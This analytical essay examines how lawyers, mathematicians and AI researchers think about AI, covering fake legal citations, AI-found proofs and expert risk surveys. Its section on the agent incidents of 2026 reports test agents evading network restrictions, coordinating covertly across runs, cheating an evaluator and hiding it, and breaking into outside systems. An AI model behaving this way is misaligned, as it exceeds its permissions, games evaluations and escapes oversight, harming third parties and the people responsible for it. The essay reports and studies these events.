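Castel did not fully believe Schwartz. To sanction the lawyers on his own initiative, Castel had to find that they had acted in bad faith, which he could legally infer from "conscious avoidance". This means deliberately not confirming a fact that one knows is very probably true. It does not cover someone who actually believed the fact was false. Castel found that when Schwartz prepared the affidavit of 25 April, he was aware of a high probability that *Varghese* and *Zicherman* did not exist. The affidavit did not disclose that Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. Castel called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz could not imagine fabrication until 4 May.

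Schwartz had also changed his account, first claiming that ChatGPT had supplemented his research, then admitting that he had used nothing else apart from a failed attempt on Fastcase. Castel fined him, his partner and their firm $5,000 jointly. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable, and that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April.

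The search-engine idea explains the brief of 1 March much better than it explains the following weeks, when Schwartz had a strong reason to keep quiet whatever he believed. An honest mistake was also his best defence, so his testimony about his beliefs needs some other evidence to support it. His prompts provide a little, because he typed them before he was in trouble and they look like the requests of someone who expected to retrieve something.

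Peter LoDuca, the partner who signed the brief, would have acted the same way even with a better mental model of ChatGPT. He read none of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. To get Schwartz an extension, he also told the court that he was going on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was going.

Castel then attached the fake *Varghese* case to his order as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), an account by a law librarian, describes how Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of *Varghese*, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within a few days. During that time, a lawyer who searched either database to check whether *Varghese* existed could have found it.

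### How common are invented citations?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court were really an issue. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). He had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. At that rate, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

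Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall. He also thinks the problem is smaller than its fame: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His count depends on several things besides the tools, though. It is roughly

K = N · u · e · (1 − c) · d,

where N is the number of filings, u the share written with AI, e the share of those that contain invented material, c the share of these that someone corrects before filing, and d the share of the remainder that a court notices and writes about. Better tools lower e. More careful lawyers raise c, which also brings the count down, and so would judges who no longer think a fake citation is worth a written decision. If twice as many lawyers used AI while the tools became half as likely to invent anything, the count would not change at all. Charlotin may also still find more decisions from recent months.

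The British figures show no such decline. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a list of suspected and confirmed cases in the UK. It had 76 cases on 3 September, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), and had reached 100 by 28 October, the date of his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). However, the two counts use different rules, and a list attracts more reports as it becomes well known.

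According to UNC Law Library, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026, and about 60 percent involved people representing themselves. The remaining cases, roughly 420 over three years, involved lawyers, in a country with more than a million of them. The librarian adds that the public sees only the lawyers who were caught and then written about by a court. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate for lawyers who use AI, because nobody knows how many filings they prepared with it.

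### Tools sold as free of hallucination

Schwartz had used a general chatbot. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), chatbots were still the most common source of the errors that courts caught. Legal research vendors encouraged lawyers to think their products were different. Charlotin compared the vendors' past and present advertising and found that most had promised too much and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

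Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and found that the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so these are not rates of invented cases. A lawyer who believed the vendors' advertising at the time had an inflated picture of the tools. The tests date from 2024, however, and the products have changed a great deal since, so a lawyer who quotes these rates today may have an outdated picture. UNC Law Library gave the same rates in the present tense in June 2026.

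Newer models do not always do better. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. Early GPT-4o models invented far fewer than GPT-3.5 had, but GPT-5.1 did worse again, at 6.57 percent. At that rate a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one false one with probability

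1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰ ≈ 0.74,

if the errors are independent. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and a free chatbot is a poor guide to a paid legal product. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who explains the fall in court cases by better models alone.

Users cannot always tell which kind of product they are using. In November 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quoted a *Guardian* report that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Schwartz had mistaken a chatbot for a search engine, but the prosecutor apparently used a search engine and got text from a language model. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

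### Ignorance or haste?

By 2026, American judges had little patience with lawyers who said they had not known the risks of using AI. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. It held that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". The lawyer blamed inaccurate summaries on public websites, but the judges checked the sites she named and found no such summaries. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. They did not decide what she had believed about AI, and their rule did not require them to.

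A lawyer in a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, still did not check his citations properly after a warning from the court. Whatever he believed at first, he certainly knew of the risk by then. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts that his opponents found 13 fake citations and invented quotations from eight real cases, and told the court that he might have used an AI model. He then cited more false authorities in his response to the court's order about sanctions, and again in a new brief. In February 2026 the judge imposed a sanction that ended the case because the lawyer had failed to "learn from his mistakes", as quoted in National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026).

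Ignorance and haste are harder to separate in a Kansas patent case. According to the lawyer's sworn account in Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), he had written most of a brief himself and asked ChatGPT for supporting case law, which he intended to check before filing but never did. His mother and an aunt were dying in hospital at the time. This sounds like haste, and his plan to check the cases suggests that he did not think ChatGPT was infallible. But he also called himself a novice, and said he had told ChatGPT to take the role of a judge because he thought this would help it find the best cases. He misunderstood how the system works. Such a prompt makes the text sound more like a judgment but doesn't give the system any more cases.

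Four other lawyers had put their names to filings in that case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026), in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc*, found that all five had broken the rules. One had read the drafts in full on the day they were due, but none of the quotations caught his attention. Another had not looked at them. The fines totaled $12,000, according to Merken's *Judge fines lawyers $12,000 over AI-generated submissions in patent case*.

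In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, decided by Judge Choe-Groves in August 2026, a lawyer made a mistake out of haste while editing a draft that an AI system had helped him write. He knew the draft needed editing and thought he had finished, but he had jumped from section to section and missed a page that argued for the wrong meaning of a patent term. He noticed the mistake, told the other side and then the court, and received no sanction.

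*United States v. Farris* shows a subtler misunderstanding. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit (2026), a lawyer with a 40-year career had his staff upload court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, then spent six hours working on the draft it produced. He said he was unfamiliar with the program. All the cases he cited were real, but three quotations were false, and the brief said one decision had reversed a sentence increase that it had upheld. Someone who had learned from *Mata* to check whether cases exist would have found them all on Westlaw. Elrod noted that errors now often take this form, which is harder to recognise.

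These lawyers' accounts suggest that ignorance of hallucination has become a less important cause of false citations. But they are weak evidence of the size of that change, because the courts have changed which excuses help a lawyer. In 2023 a lawyer could hope that pleading ignorance would help him, whereas in 2026 he does better to say that he knew he should check but was overwhelmed, even if he had in fact trusted the AI's output.

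### Mathematicians' expectations, 2023 to 2026

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tends to say which AI model he is judging and when, so readers can follow his opinions over time. His early expectations were fairly high. In *Embracing Change and Resetting Expectations* (2023), an essay for Microsoft, he predicted that AI of 2026, properly used, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research.

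He was less impressed by the models he could already use. In September 2024 he tried OpenAI's o1 and wrote on the social network Mastodon that using it was like advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. Earlier models had seemed to him like an incompetent one. He thought one or two more rounds of improvement might bring the models to the level of a competent student, which would make them of real use in research.

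Two months later the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems of which the best models solved less than 2 percent. Tao expected that AI would need at least several years to solve the hard ones he had seen. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, thought that getting even one of them right would be well beyond existing systems. In December 2024 OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark, announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent. When Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI later released, it measured only about 10 percent. That was still five times the previous best, and the improvement took less than half a year.

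Enthusiasts made mistakes too. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The executive deleted his post. That December Tao still doubted that current tools were close to general intelligence, and proposed the phrase "artificial general cleverness" to describe their abilities. In January 2026 he reported that AI had solved one of the Erdős problems more or less by itself.

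Much bigger results followed. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

By July someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns a map F that takes a list of numbers to another list of the same length by means of polynomials. Its Jacobian determinant,

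J = det(∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ),

measures how much F stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture held that if J is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo F. To refute it, one needs a map with constant J that sends two different points a and b to the same place, F(a) = F(b), because then nothing can undo it. Fable's example shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was extremely quick to verify, and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

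A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Those zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Two years before the proof, Gowers had doubted that AI could answer even one of the hard questions on a test.

### Accepting the ability and objecting anyway

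On 11 September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians value a solution largely because finding it has usually meant understanding something new. A company that pursues the solution for its own sake can find it without gaining much of that understanding.

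This can be disputed, because a correct proof gives mathematicians something to study wherever it came from. Tao's own "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample is an attempt to understand a result after the fact. Still, the declaration is good evidence that people can oppose a use of AI without having a low opinion of its abilities.

Other mathematicians, meanwhile, used AI in their work. *Quanta Magazine* reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. Actual use is probably higher, because some authors use AI without disclosing it. Tao predicted in 2023 that AI would become a trustworthy co-author, and mathematicians now disagree about whether it may be called one. Thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans, while OpenAI signs papers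 as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

### Why did mathematicians change their minds so fast?

Part of the answer is that mathematicians can check the results. If a determinant is claimed to be constant and isn't, the only reasonable conclusion is that the claim is wrong, whereas Schwartz could suppose that a case he couldn't find was unpublished or hard to access. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a legal citation is easy to check as well. Avianca's lawyers checked a whole brief in two weeks, and Schwartz himself checked *Varghese* but misread the correct result.

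The results in mathematics were also public. Anyone could read the Jacobian counterexample, and Bloom could publicly correct OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems. Lawyers and doctors seldom see a colleague's best work with AI, because of confidentiality and because, as interviews have found, people hide it.

Direct use probably mattered too. Tao formed his view of o1 by giving it problems whose answers he could judge, and he kept trying later models. A mathematician can do this in an afternoon at little risk, since a failed proof harms nobody. A lawyer who wants to learn where a product fails has to test it on practice material or risk a client's case.

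It was also much easier for Tao to change his mind. He had said from the start that he expected better models, so he could revise his opinion with each one without embarrassment, whereas Schwartz would have had to confess his mistake to a federal judge. If Schwartz had discovered the fabrication privately, on a practice question, he might have stopped thinking of ChatGPT as a search engine the same day.

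These explanations are hard to separate by looking at one profession alone. Checkable answers helped mathematicians notice AI's progress, but they also helped cause it, because developers can train models on problems that have them. Mathematicians may have changed their minds quickly mainly because the evidence was overwhelming. A doctor who has changed her opinion of AI less since 2024 isn't necessarily slower to learn, because she has seen nothing in her own field that compares with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

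The profession as a whole may not have changed its mind. Tao and the other medallists are unusual mathematicians, and Tao is an unusually keen experimenter. The share of papers that disclose using AI is broader evidence, but it measures use rather than belief, as the scientists' usage records do.

### What fame does to the evidence

People know about both cases because of how they turned out. *Mata* was the first case of its kind to attract wide attention, and newspapers around the world reported its embarrassing details. By June 2026, other courts had cited it 289 times, according to Lexis. A lawyer who hears about it at every training session may come to think that AI invents most of what it cites. Charlotin has looked at more of these cases than almost anyone, and his remark that there are not that many is a useful correction.

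In mathematics, the public hears mostly about AI's successes, because AI companies choose which problems to attempt and seldom publish a list of the ones they failed to solve. If a company tried 200 famous problems and solved four, the public would hear about the four and might well infer that the next problem would be solved too. Each proof is still correct and shows that a system can do something many experts had thought was years away, but readers can't tell from it how often the system would succeed on a problem that someone else picked.

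The same selection applies to beliefs. Nearly all the famous cases of people overestimating AI ended badly, and in nearly all the famous cases of people underestimating it, AI has since proved them wrong. Mathematicians who doubted in 2024 that AI would solve their favourite problem, and are still right, go unreported. Some lawyers must have mistaken ChatGPT for a search engine in March 2023 but asked it about points so well settled that it cited real cases. They won or lost their motions as usual and had no reason to change their minds about ChatGPT.

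## How ideas about AI shape judgments of its dangers

When doctors, lawyers and academics talk about the dangers of AI, they mostly mean false output, leaked documents, blame and loss of skills. Researchers reported the first two worries in Wiley's survey, and lawyers and medical students raised the other two in interviews.

These are all dangers of AI as a tool, because each one requires a person to do something, such as file the brief or paste in the discharge letter. That person could prevent the harm by checking more or using the tool less. Checking is little help against a criminal who uses AI well, or against loss of control, where people can no longer stop or correct a system that takes actions. None of those surveys and interviews measured both what professionals think AI is and how much they fear misuse or loss of control, so they can't show whether a doctor who thinks of AI as autocomplete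 worries less about an agent with access to patient records.

### Worries that come with a high opinion of AI

Young mathematicians worry about AI largely because it works. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October 2026 for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). Of those who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to do so over the previous couple of months. Whatever their general opinion of AI, respondents tended to worry about its effects beyond mathematics, strain on peer reviewers, and unequal access to computing power. One feared that a university would rather pay 2,000 for AI use than 40,000 a year for a postdoc. Another planned to move into AI safety if the risk to humanity seemed serious enough.

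The survey spread by email lists and word of mouth, and Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, so respondents may since have become more pessimistic. Losing a career is a different harm from an invented citation, but it still depends on what universities and companies choose to do with a capable tool.

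*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring people's ideas about AI together with their fears of it, though in another profession. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for the report, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The practitioners urged governments to treat AI as a strategic environment and not just as a tool to acquire. They disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered. A majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept.

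That last finding sounds more alarming than it may be. If p is the risk someone expects and c the most she would accept, the survey counts the people for whom

p ≥ c.

The majority includes an officer who expects a risk of 1 percent and would accept 0.1 percent, but not a colleague who expects 10 percent and would accept 20 percent, even though the colleague thinks AI is ten times as dangerous. These results also describe the whole group, so they don't show that people who think of AI as an environment expect more risk than others do.

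### Tool or agent?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) directly measures how AI researchers' ideas about AI relate to their fear of it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About one in ten replied, giving a sample of 111, two thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI.

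Their answers formed two clusters, and people who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others. The first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", combines the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

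This pattern is partly circular, because each cluster already includes a judgment about danger. Some people also hold views from both clusters. In the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people overstate those risks. Since the two figures add up to 120 percent, at least 20 percent of the sample must have agreed with both.

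Field also gives average answers by occupation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Academics | Industry | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
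| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |

Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.70 points on whether AI's risks are overstated and by 1.64 points on whether people could switch it off, but by only 0.36 points on whether it will develop a drive to preserve itself. So the academics felt safer because they had more faith that someone could stop AI, not because they pictured it as more passive. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

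The less worried respondents also knew less about AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew at least a fair amount about it.) Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which covers ways to supervise AI systems that outperform people. Among those familiar with it, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

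Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people may also learn the vocabulary because they are worried. A researcher who begins to fear that AI will resist correction will read about it and soon come across the term "instrumental convergence", while a colleague who thinks the danger is remote has no reason to. The correlation between knowing that term and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which means the two share about 5 percent of their variation.

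Safety researchers probably account for some of the gap between respondents who knew scalable oversight well and the others, since their job requires the vocabulary and attracts people worried about AI. About 25 respondents knew the term well. If seven of them were safety researchers who all rejected the off-switch statement, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed with it from 15 percent to about 21 percent. That would narrow the gap but not close it.

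The survey included an experiment that helps show which way the causation runs. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or a neutral magazine article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to establish an effect, and the warnings changed opinions no more than would be expected by chance. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a subject well.

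### Estimates of catastrophe

In 2023 the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the results for 1,321 researchers. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking such a question promotes the idea of an existential threat, and reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part.

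Researchers gave a very different impression when they answered an open question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 and found that only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team argues that such answers are valuable for showing how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

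O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence, but the answers don't establish that. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry most about fake news because she sees it every day. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" as a separate worry, which another 4 percent of respondents named.

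Support for restraint among AI researchers has probably grown since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. In the 2024 survey, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent supported it (Tech Brew, 2025). The two questions are too different to measure how much opinion has moved, because someone can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting to slow it down.

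People who work at AI companies are among the most worried about AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the leading companies are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger supported caution without claiming to know how powerful AI will be, and began her reason for signing with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity".

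Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

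These figures are hard to compare. If the risk is the same every year, a total risk P over n years means a yearly risk of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A risk of 10 percent in a decade converts to about 1 percent a year, and Williams's estimate converts to 33 percent a year. Irving's can't be converted. Two employees who both call AI "very dangerous" may therefore disagree about the yearly risk by a factor of 30, or they may disagree less and be imagining different policies.

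A lawyer who asked a chatbot what experts think would get a misleadingly uniform answer. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88 percent of answers. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys of experts, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist.

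### What experts and forecasters disagree about

A person might expect disaster because she thinks AI will become extremely powerful, or because she thinks people will handle it badly. Forecasters can separate the two by asking about harm under different rates of progress. If F is fast progress and H is some harm, then

P(H) = P(F) · P(H | F) + (1 − P(F)) · P(H | not F).

P(F) depends on what AI is and can become, while P(H | F) depends largely on how the world responds to it.

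In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at prediction, put the existential risk from AI roughly ten times lower than subject experts did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in spring 2026, reports that superforecasters nevertheless expected faster AI progress than experts did. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

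If superforecasters still consider extinction unlikely, it can't be because they have a low opinion of AI's ability. They must have more confidence in how people will respond, or see more steps between a capable system and a catastrophe. However, the two studies had different participants and were several years apart, so the superforecasters of 2026 may be more worried than those in the tournament.

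All three groups probably underestimated AI. Its 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and their median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. METR has since estimated that the 50 percent horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the 80 percent horizon grew as fast, it would exceed seven hours by the end of the year. Experts had been cautious about mathematics too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Brandenberger and colleagues note that an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, came out in September 2026, less than a year after the forecast.

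How much such errors matter depends on the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that experts expect losses from cybercrime in 2031 to be about 52 percent higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. If losses are 100 with slow progress and 152 with rapid progress, a person who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance expects losses of about 110, and one who gives it an 80 percent chance expects about 142. Their forecasts of harm differ by less than a third, even though they disagree strongly about AI. The effect could be far larger for extinction, since someone may think it can happen only if progress is rapid.

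Some of the harms experts foresee don't require AI to have goals. The median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040, because AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. A lawyer who is sure that AI is only a tool could accept that forecast, since a government would be using the tool.

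Accurate forecasts of AI's abilities don't prove that someone is right about its dangers either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, which is a reason to take their view of AI's near future seriously. But the benchmarks didn't test their view of how AI would affect the world.

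### The agent incidents of 2026

Events have begun to test the two ideas. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026).

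Someone who thought of a language model as autocomplete would have struggled to foresee this. She would expect an agent to get stuck or write broken code, and would see no reason for hundreds of agents to coordinate. Her idea is still true at its technical core, but it leaves out the loop that lets an agent act on its predictions.

The idea that AI is a controllable tool held up somewhat better. People had given the agents their task, and METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which isn't a drive of their own in any strong sense. People also stopped them. But the belief that people can always turn AI off assumes that they will notice in time, and these agents had been talking for a while in a place where nobody intended them to talk. *Who Can Say No?* endorses a panel's conclusion that stopping this incident offers no assurance about more capable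 systems.

Instrumental convergence explains the break-in better than the picture of AI as a parrot or as a machine with a will to survive. Access to other computers and knowledge of the scoring rules help with almost any test, so an agent may seek them whatever its task. The incident supports the idea that AI agents pursue such subgoals, but it is little evidence that AI develops a wish to preserve itself.

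After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one incident per 35,000 transcripts. At the same rate, a company that ran 10,000 sessions a day would have an incident every three or four days. Tests of hacking ability make this behaviour more likely, so an agent that sorts invoices at a law firm should cause far fewer incidents. Still, a lawyer who had watched 500 sessions go well would have learned almost nothing about the risk of an event this rare.

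Cotra (2026) points out in *Science and speculation* that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop. Companies have since done all three. She wrote this in May, before the break-in, and could already refer to thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards.

### Fast progress and slow institutions

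Someone can accept all this and still expect AI to change society gradually. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They rate those abilities much higher than people who think of AI as autocomplete do. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. A system that diagnoses better than a doctor still needs approval, insurance, integration with the hospital's records and staff who know when to overrule it.

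This argument is strong for harms that come from adopting AI, such as the loss of jobs or skills. It is weaker for the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents came out of the developer's own test and caused harm without anyone having to adopt them. Kapoor and his co-authors could reply that the right defence was better security at Hugging Face, and they do call society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks.

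A hospital that is slow to use an agent spares its patients the agent's early mistakes, but a slow regulator leaves them less protected. In a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 foreign policy experts, only 5 percent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. In the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner recall the strategist Andy Marshall's warning that the worst error is to misjudge one's own institution's capacity to adapt. A law firm's partners could have an accurate idea of AI and still misjudge how well their firm can adapt to it.

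### Weak but dangerous, strong but safe

Many people who think little of AI's abilities still consider it dangerous. One of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worried about how people deploy "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit, rather than about a rogue superintelligence. Another was most worried that people fail to recognise that current AI is not intelligent. In Field's survey, a respondent thought neural networks would never produce AGI (an AI better at science than the best human scientists), but warned against letting a neural network control a vehicle directly. These critics think AI is dangerous because others trust it too much, and evidence that it is even weaker than they thought would alarm them more.

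Improving a system doesn't automatically remove this danger, because people may let a better system decide more cases unchecked. A system that is wrong in 20 percent of cases makes 20 errors if it decides 100 cases, while one that is wrong in 2 percent makes 40 if it decides 2,000. Misuse and loss of control become more serious as systems improve. Someone who comes to think more highly of AI may therefore worry about a different danger but be about as worried as before.

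Expecting AI to become highly capable doesn't imply being highly concerned about it either. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, 51 percent thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, defined as a system at least as good as people at most tasks, and 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38 percent held both views. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry, so at most about 6 percent of those who considered AGI inevitable could have done so. O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, which is separate from the study of AI's research ideas. Bao and others classed 40.9 percent of the scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 percent of the public.

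Others who think AI is powerful oppose slowing its development. Axios reports that the Trump administration sees slowing down as a threat in itself because it believes China won't pause. The administration fears a rival having a powerful technology, so the more powerful it thinks AI is, the less it wants to wait.

Others believe in AI's power but do nothing about it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher's account of a safety event that October, reports that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Some say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, yet they seem to live as before. According to the essay, academics are reluctant to speculate because of the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. Cotra compares science to a court that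 excludes some good evidence. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra estimates that a scientific consensus took about eighty more years. A professor trained in that tradition may privately expect a great deal of AI, and fear it, but decline to put a number on a danger that nobody has measured. On a survey, her caution would look the same as a colleague's belief that AI is only autocomplete.
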